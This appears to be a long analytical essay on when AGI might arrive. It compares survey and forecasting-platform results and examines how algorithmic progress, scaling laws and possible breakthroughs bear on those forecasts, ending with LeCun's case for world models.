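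The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski prefers to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he thinks both describe human-level performance, and to take the median response instead of the mean probability. This makes the 50% date 2073, so a single survey can support 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski finds that the HLMI result has been reported far more widely than the FAOL one. He has only moderate confidence in merging the questions and very low confidence that the median is the better way to combine people's answers. If some respondents took FAOL to depend on employers' decisions, the merged date also mixes a forecast of what machines can do with a forecast of what companies will do.

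The definition matters less on Metaculus, at least for the median forecast. The harder question also requires the AI to pass a long interrogation by suspicious judges and to assemble a model car with a robot, and its median date is three years and two months later than the easier question's. The gap is wider among forecasters who expect slow progress, with the upper quartiles almost seven years apart. That makes sense if the robot is the main extra obstacle, because forecasters who think robotics will be easy have little reason to give the two questions different dates.

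In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians do not strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But some forecasters may also believe that a machine could surpass people intellectually before it could assemble a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires.

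If transformative AI is defined by economic growth, it could arrive more than five years after AGI. Metaculus also asks how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI, and the median of 35 forecasters is 7.4% a year. That would be very high by historical standards, but far below the 30% or so that forecasters often require for "transformative" AI.

Erdil could be described as expecting AGI in 2027 or in 2040, depending on the definition. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. An AI that good at games could probably handle the Atari game in Metaculus's easier question, although it might need more than the permitted 100 hours of practice. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

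### Working out the LEAP forecast

LEAP's forecast is easy to misread because it has two parts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public quantify their beliefs about AI. The panel also includes policy researchers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. In the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

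The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports that the median expert gave 80% for the first part. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading above these figures gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. A reader could easily take this to mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. But the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, which is 40%. The same multiplication gives the rest of the curve:

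| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625), which is halfway between the 50% they give for 2050 and the 75% they give for 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, their overall median is 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80% for the first part, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40%, and their overall median is also later than that.

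These results are approximate because the two medians need not belong to the same person. Suppose a panel has three members:

- Ana is 95% sure that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, she gives a 30% chance that it comes by 2050.
- Ben's figures are 80% and 70%.
- Carla's figures are 50% and 50%.

The median first answer is 80% and the median second answer is 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each member's two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 28.5%, 56% and 25%, with a median of 28.5%. An exact figure for LEAP would require multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

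The question also asks when panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after a qualifying system appears. Somebody has to test the system in every non-physical occupation, and more than half the panel has to accept the results. If that took three years, a forecast of agreement in 2057 would mean the system existed in 2054. The delay might be much shorter if the system was obviously good enough, and enthusiastic panelists might even agree before a system qualifies. The institute describes the milestone more loosely in a footnote, so it is somewhat unclear what the panelists had in mind, though both versions concern non-physical work.

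LEAP's experts think AI could change the world drastically before the 2050s. In the same wave, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would reach level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society while still failing at some office jobs. The Metaculus growth forecasts suggest that AGI could also arrive without transforming society, so a forecast of one event is not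 a reliable forecast of the other.

### Where forecasters still disagree

Forecasters who set a higher bar for AGI don't always give later dates, which suggests that definitions don't explain most of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match top human experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on most of their tasks. TED-AI is harder to achieve in that respect, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their version about a 20% chance by 2039.

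LEAP has two requirements that TED-AI lacks: the system must be on sale, and it must cost at most five times as much as human labour. These requirements could delay the date by a few years, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of decades unless companies kept such a system to themselves or its running costs stayed very high.

The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. LEAP's question does not include this assumption. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% = 35%. Even with a 60% chance of a slowdown, it would be 20%, which LEAP's experts do not reach until 2039. The assumption therefore explains some of the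 gap between the forecasts, but a large disagreement about the technology remains.

Timing probably also explains some of the difference. LEAP's panelists answered half a year before METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. They might give earlier dates today, but their past answers suggest the change would be modest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's impact both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, the experts' average rose by only 0.2 points on the Richter scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39, even though models had improved a great deal in between.

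In an older comparison, two groups of forecasters used the same definition of AGI, the harder one from Metaculus. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters in 2022 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of very successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which presumably explains part of the difference. Samotsvety had also studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters, but 80,000 Hours warns that people who choose to study AI may be the ones who already think it is important.

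Superforecasters and AI experts now largely agree, at least in LEAP, where their median years are 2047 and 2050. Both medians are about two decades later than Hassabis's forecast, even though his definition is at least as demanding as LEAP's. Company leaders see new models first, but they also have money to raise and products to sell. 80,000 Hours thinks they were too optimistic in the past but have been among the most accurate about recent progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the last 18 months, when superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

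The LEAP experts' median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2030, about 27 years before their overall median for AGI. They evidently think AI will take a long time to get from doing a day of programming to doing every office occupation. Kokotajlo thinks AI will help close that gap quickly by taking over AI research.

Group medians also hide disagreements that are much larger than those between groups. In Adamczewski's merged version of the 2023 survey, a quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Even close colleagues who use the same definition and the same model can differ this much. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave a date by which an automated coder was 90% likely to exist. These were their forecasts:

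| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' medians are only about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. All three thought an automated coder could arrive within a year. They disagreed mostly about how long it might take if the current trend failed, and that possibility hardly affects a median.

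Medians can also exaggerate a disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 13 years later. But Erdil still gives a 10–20% chance to an intelligence explosion within about three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel reports that neither considers this a huge difference, and that both think society needs a plan in either case.

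## What counts as a breakthrough, and how often do they come?

Forecasters who agree that AGI needs a breakthrough can still disagree by decades about when it will come, because some are thinking of a better way to train language models and others of a replacement for them. In this dispute, a breakthrough is a discovery that gives AI an ability that scaling up existing methods would not have given it in the same period. How often breakthroughs come depends on how large a discovery has to be to count.

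### Engineering gains, training methods and paradigms

The smallest advances are engineering gains, such as filtering training data more carefully or rewriting code so that chips spend less time idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives an example of how these gains add up. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2's test scores for $73, about 600 times less. The essay tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to faster code and 8 to better data. These guesses multiply to 600, so they would explain the whole reduction without a new paradigm.

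A new training method for the same kind of model is a bigger step. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 were still language models, but reinforcement learning had taught them to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that the early ones did as well on mathematics and science tests as ordinary models pretrained with about ten times as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, scaling alone would have taken about 20 months to produce the same gain.

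Progress also sped up. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning may not explain all of the speedup, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

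The largest discoveries change the paradigm, meaning the kind of system researchers build. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, convinced much of the field that deep learning (training networks with many layers on a lot of data) worked better than hand-designed methods. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a compressed memory of what came before. Patel notes that the transformer's inventors wanted to beat the best translation programs, and that the same design later proved good at predicting text and generating images.

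How new a system must be to count as a new paradigm is a matter of judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* pictures the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. An AGI that dropped the transformer but kept deep learning, as LeCun expects, would be a much closer relative than one that dropped both.

"AGI needs a breakthrough" is therefore a different claim at each size:

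- If engineering gains count, the claim is almost certainly true, but it is no reason to expect a delay, because companies make such gains all the time.
- If AGI needs another training method as important as reasoning, a forecast based on recent trends may already allow for it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that past trends already include some substantial advances.
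- If AGI needs a new paradigm, progress on today's models says much less about the date.

### Where past progress came from

Early studies suggested that progress came steadily, through small improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a 2013 study in which Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware, in fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and they usually came in increments that added up fairly smoothly over the years. She considered these figures optimistic because people tend to measure problems where progress is fast.

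In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch, analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the computing power needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. They inferred this from the improvement that larger training budgets could not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting the inputs. The simplest version of the method assumes that capability equals the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computing power, so a better algorithm helps small and large models equally.

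Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption, first by replacing a small transformer's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the modern components improved efficiency 7.9-fold, far less than 22,000-fold. Multiplying the separate effects gave a larger gain, 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

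They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, these formulas describe the loss, the penalty for poor predictions:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C<sup>−0.067</sup>

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C<sup>−0.093</sup>

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is larger in size, so its loss falls faster as C grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that its advantage in efficiency grows in proportion to about C<sup>0.28</sup>, which means that every tenfold increase in computing power nearly doubles it. In the experiments the advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, it reaches the hundreds:

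| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| **All changes multiplied** | **About 3,360-fold** |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. If so, much of the progress that had seemed to come from many new ideas came from two that became more valuable as companies spent more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the paper may understate how much gains depend on scale. The paper counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain, but other researchers have found gains of 7-fold or 20-fold that grow with scale.

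The exact figures are uncertain because the experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million adjustable values, and the budgets of 2023 were more than 10,000 times larger than those used in the experiments. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, although the same two changes still account for most of it. Discussing an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the pattern might change at scales nobody tested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the dependence on scale as conclusively shown, but experiments this small can't establish it conclusively.

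Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, but Patel's experiment, mentioned earlier, did. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. (Patel later spoke of 2026, but the newest recipe and text are from 2025.) The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the newest came from the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, then compared them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

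At Patel and Han's largest budget, six years of improvements in data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and six years of improvements in recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They consider the two gains mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But fully independent efficiency gains would multiply to about 44-fold, and their combined estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. As in the other experiment, the gains seem to overlap when measured in computing power.

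Patel and Han acknowledge three limits of their study. Small models can't absorb much, so they benefit unusually from carefully chosen text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. The best training data for easy multiple-choice questions may also differ from the best data for programming or hard problem-solving. Finally, they think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a small experiment can't show that benefit.

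The two studies are compatible, because each leaves out what the other found most important. Gundlach and colleagues scored every model on the same kind of text it had trained on, so they could not detect gains from better data. Patel and Han began in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, so they left out its effect. Both found that later changes to the network brought modest gains, at least in small models. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explained most of the recent progress, though he saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more.

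Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves overall also vary widely, with those Epoch AI collected ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. So the studies are better evidence about which discoveries mattered than about how much progress to expect each year.

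### How often breakthroughs have come

Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Counting everything since 2010 gives four landmarks in 16 years, or one every four years, but the rate falls to one every eight years if only deep learning and the transformer count. Any such list depends on hindsight and taste. This one omits backpropagation, the method for training networks with many layers that researchers popularised in the 1980s.

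Redwood Research gives a lower rate, about one every ten years, for discoveries that push AI's programming ability far above its previous trend. Both counts can be right, because a discovery can be important without breaking a trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it delivers at once, and says large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies. The initial gain from reasoning models, equal to about 20 months of growing budgets, was not a large jump by that measure.

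Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait for the next paradigm with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last paradigm arrived *a* years ago, the chance that the next arrives within *t* years is t / (a + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old on this list, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16.

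The essay concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take the next few years seriously. That is fair, but the same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years to arrive.

The result also depends on the starting year. If we count from 1956, when AI became a research field, 70 years have passed without AGI, and the formula gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years. A report published by Open Philanthropy starts from the same record of failure but takes account of the number of researchers and the computing power they use, both of which have grown enormously since 1956.

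### An illustration with random arrivals

Suppose the discoveries AGI needs arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.3 a year. This is an illustration, not a forecast, though the rate is close to that of the landmarks since 2010. Over six years, the expected number is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If arrivals are independent, the chance of none is e<sup>−1.8</sup>, or 17%, so the chance of at least one is 83%. The chance of exactly one is 1.8 × e<sup>−1.8</sup>, or 30%, which leaves 54% for two or more after rounding. The same calculation for lower rates gives:

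| Discoveries per year | At least one within six years | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 54% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 59% | 23% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 12% | 2% |

Halving the rate from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the chance of getting one discovery by less than a third, but lowers the chance of getting three by more than three quarters. A forecaster who thinks several discoveries are missing therefore needs to be much more careful about the rate.

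The model assumes that AGI needs every discovery. If half of them are irrelevant, the 0.15 row applies. The model also allows no time for development. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, although Astral Codex Ten argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up and would not have to repeat that. If discoveries must come at least two years before the deadline, the chances in the top row fall to 70%, 34% and 12%.

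Discoveries also depend on one another. Reinforcement learning reinforces successes, so it can improve a model only if the model sometimes gets the right answer. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to do so. A missing discovery may likewise be out of reach until another is made, and then come quickly.

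The rate is unlikely to stay constant. More people work on AI every year, and AI itself now does some of the research. If the rate started at 0.3 a year and grew by 20% annually, the chance of at least three discoveries within six years would be 63%, compared with 27% at a constant rate. More computing power may help too. Forethought argues that with 2026 budgets, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so researchers would need less insight to see its value. But the easiest discoveries may come first, which would slow the rate. Unless a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, Redwood Research also expects trend-breaking discoveries to become rarer as the field grows, because the work of many teams averages out.

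### Is needing one or two more discoveries a serious obstacle?

Optimists point out that new ideas have kept arriving. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* notes that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, some people said AGI would need something more. They were arguably right, and reasoning models followed the next year. The first of these models led one participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* to expect AGI sooner, because it showed that leading companies could change their methods when the old ones brought diminishing returns. Hassabis puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

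Astral Codex Ten goes further and predicts that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, find one that works and carry on. That is possible, but it assumes one of the proposals is good enough. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods perform worse than existing ones in small experiments and better only at large scale. Finding such a method could take many expensive failures.

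Sceptics reply that nobody can count unknown problems in advance. A researcher in 1960 who thought AI was one or two ideas away, for example, could not have listed what was missing. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, a simple neural network, and the New York Times reported that such a machine would one day walk, talk and be conscious. By the early 1970s most researchers had turned to programs with hand-written rules. Some interviewed doctors about how they recognised infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules. These rules left out everything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. Neural networks did not become the dominant approach until the 2010s.

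Solving one problem also tends to expose the next. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a cycle in which a new model amazes people, they call it AGI, and after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. He finds it hard to predict how many times this will repeat. The *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, for example, tries to model the process by treating progress towards AGI as an accumulation of fundamental insights. The forecast from such a model depends heavily on the assumed number of insights AGI requires. At 0.3 discoveries a year, there is a 54% chance of at least two within six years, but only a 1% chance of at least six.

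The number of missing discoveries is unknown, as the sceptics say, and it could be zero. Suppose a forecaster accepts Hassabis's 50% chance that nothing big is missing and divides the rest equally between one discovery and two. At a rate of 0.3 discoveries a year, there is an 84% chance of having every necessary idea within six years. If the alternatives are two discoveries and six, the chance is still 64%, because most of it comes from the case where nothing is missing. This forecast therefore depends more on whether present methods are enough than on how many discoveries are needed if they are not.

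The slow decades are also weaker evidence than they look. AlexNet relied largely on ideas from the 1980s, but earlier researchers had lacked fast chips and millions of labelled photographs. Companies now have far more computing power and data, so they are less likely to take decades to test a good idea properly, though somebody still has to have the idea. The recent record is more encouraging for new training methods, which produced two of Astral Codex Ten's landmarks in the last five years, than for a successor to the transformer. Nobody has yet shown that an alternative works better at the largest scales.

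## Why do many researchers think scaling will not be enough?

Many AI researchers are more doubtful than Hassabis that present methods will lead to AGI. The best-known evidence is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted for a report on the future of the field, with 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

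Respondents also estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI, such as the hand-written medical programs of the 1970s, uses explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half and 38.2% said a quarter or less. No answers fell in between, probably because respondents chose from a short list. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI.

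Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the same report, and 31% those on robotics, or roughly 150 to 260 people per topic. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the questions on AGI, although TechSpot presents it as a share of all 475 respondents. People who work on a topic were more likely to answer questions about it. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, so specialists in symbolic methods may have pushed up the 61.8%.

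The survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, and a researcher who expects scaling to fail can still expect AGI by 2030, as Patel does, if they think the missing discovery will come quickly. The question also did not define "current AI approaches", so some respondents may have taken it to mean only pretraining ever larger models and counted reasoning models as a new approach. The survey came out in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning model and before most of today's agents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the report's contributors saw at the time, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory for events. The 76% is good evidence that academic researchers were sceptical in early 2025, but many of them may have changed their minds since.

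Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert report every five years. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the first main conclusion of the November 2026 edition is that scaling produced the chief advances of the last five years but is running into limits on data and computing power, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning.

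That headline overstates the AI100 panel's conclusion. By scaling, the panel means using more computing power and data to build a model. Many forecasters also count giving a finished model more time to think, and by their definition companies are still scaling. The panel doesn't expect progress to stop, either. It says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel also isn't fully independent of the AAAI report. The AI100 chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on the AAAI panel, and another AI100 member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

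### Does each improvement cost too much?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on the AAAI report, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him. He thought the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off around early 2024. Epoch AI's index shows progress speeding up soon after that, but reasoning models contributed to the increase, so Russell may still have been right about pretraining.

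The mathematics of pretraining does show steeply diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, following a power law. A common form of the law is:

loss = L<sub>min</sub> + a × C<sup>−α</sup>

L<sub>min</sub> is the loss that no model can avoid, C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. More computing power can reduce only the second term, aC<sup>−α</sup>, which is the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05. At that value, using ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the computing power.

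Other experiments give larger exponents. One follows from the formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, after finding that developers had been training models on too little data for their size:

| Source of the exponent | α | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
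| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 90 times |

The exponents are not strictly comparable, because Kaplan and colleagues assumed that L<sub>min</sub> was zero. Their measure therefore included loss that no model could remove, which makes the improvement look slower. But even with the highest exponent, each halving of the loss above L<sub>min</sub> takes 90 times as much computing power as the one before.

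Companies cite these laws to justify enormous spending, yet the laws describe very poor returns. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this the scaling paradox. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning scales even worse. He compared two charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics contest. With 100 times the test-time compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that reinforcement learning must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in test-time compute, and about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next.

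One reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write thousands of words and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it can learn from every word.

Ord also points out that reinforcement learning was cheap to scale at first because it was a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% of a training budget, making it ten times bigger raises the total cost by 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Test-time compute, by contrast, costs the company money every time somebody uses the model.

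Ord's cost argument is sound but limited. His slopes come from one early model on one contest, and they apply only to a fixed method, while companies keep making their methods more efficient. Since he wrote the essay in October 2025, models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning have gone from contest problems to famous open problems in mathematics. That may have been very expensive, but the companies could evidently afford it.

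### Small improvements in loss, large improvements in ability

The usual reply to both arguments is that a model's abilities matter more than its loss, and that small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-4. If we put these numbers into the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their transformers, the loss falls by less than a fifth, from 2.80 to 2.28. Yet GPT-2 often lost track of its subject within a page, while GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. The formula comes from much smaller models, so the exact losses are uncertain.

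Part of the explanation is that loss is an average over all words, and most words are a poor test of a model's ability. Suppose a 1,000-word solution depends on one word, and a weaker model gives that word a probability of 10% while a better model gives it 90%. The loss on that word drops from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average over the text drops by only 0.002. A model could therefore go from usually failing a problem to usually solving it without a visible change in its loss.

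Defenders of scaling also argue that small differences in reliability add up over long tasks, but this supports scaling only if errors on useful tasks fall much faster than the loss does. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time, but that requires a tenfold drop in the error rate. If ten times the computing power cut errors by only 11%, as it does the loss, the agent's success rate would rise from 37% to 41%.

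AI's abilities have apparently advanced quickly, at least in programming and mathematics, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) also reports rapid progress. A model's loss, or its error in predicting text, is thus a poor guide to its abilities. This weakens both the argument from diminishing returns and the opposite argument, that AGI must come because the loss keeps falling. A model could keep getting better at predicting text and still lack an ability that it can't learn from text.

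### LeCun: learning how the physical world works

LeCun thinks text cannot teach a model how the physical world behaves. In late 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist for about 12 years, and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how the world will change and what an action would do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he was still calling language models a dead end.

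The year's mathematical results have not changed Yann LeCun's mind. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a speech he gave in Seoul on October 12, quotes him as saying that the next breakthrough will not come from language models. He accepts that they are excellent at programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences, but says the physical world is much harder to predict. For example, he says, a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions. Transformer notes that Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still make strange mistakes.

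LeCun's present position fits the evidence better than his 2023 argument that language models were doomed because they write one word at a time and errors accumulate. If each word has a probability *e* of introducing an error, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With *e* at 0.1%, a proof of 10,000 words would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now produce long, correct proofs far more often than that. The formula holds only if mistakes can never be undone, but a reasoning model can detect an error and go back.

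His argument about data is harder to dismiss. In talks since 2024 he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried some 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest language models. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years. He concludes that developers need to train AI on much richer data than text. However, children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most, and touch and movement may matter more.

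It is also unclear whether language models lack a model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and the network used it to choose moves, so a model can evidently learn the structure behind its data. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on driving directions in New York. Its directions were almost always correct, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible roads. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Good predictions therefore do not prove that a model has learned the structure behind its data.

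LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that generates video has to predict every pixel, while a JEPA system compresses the scene into a summary and predicts the next summary. If a car drives behind a tree, the JEPA system should predict that the car will come out on the other side, without having to predict how each leaf will move.

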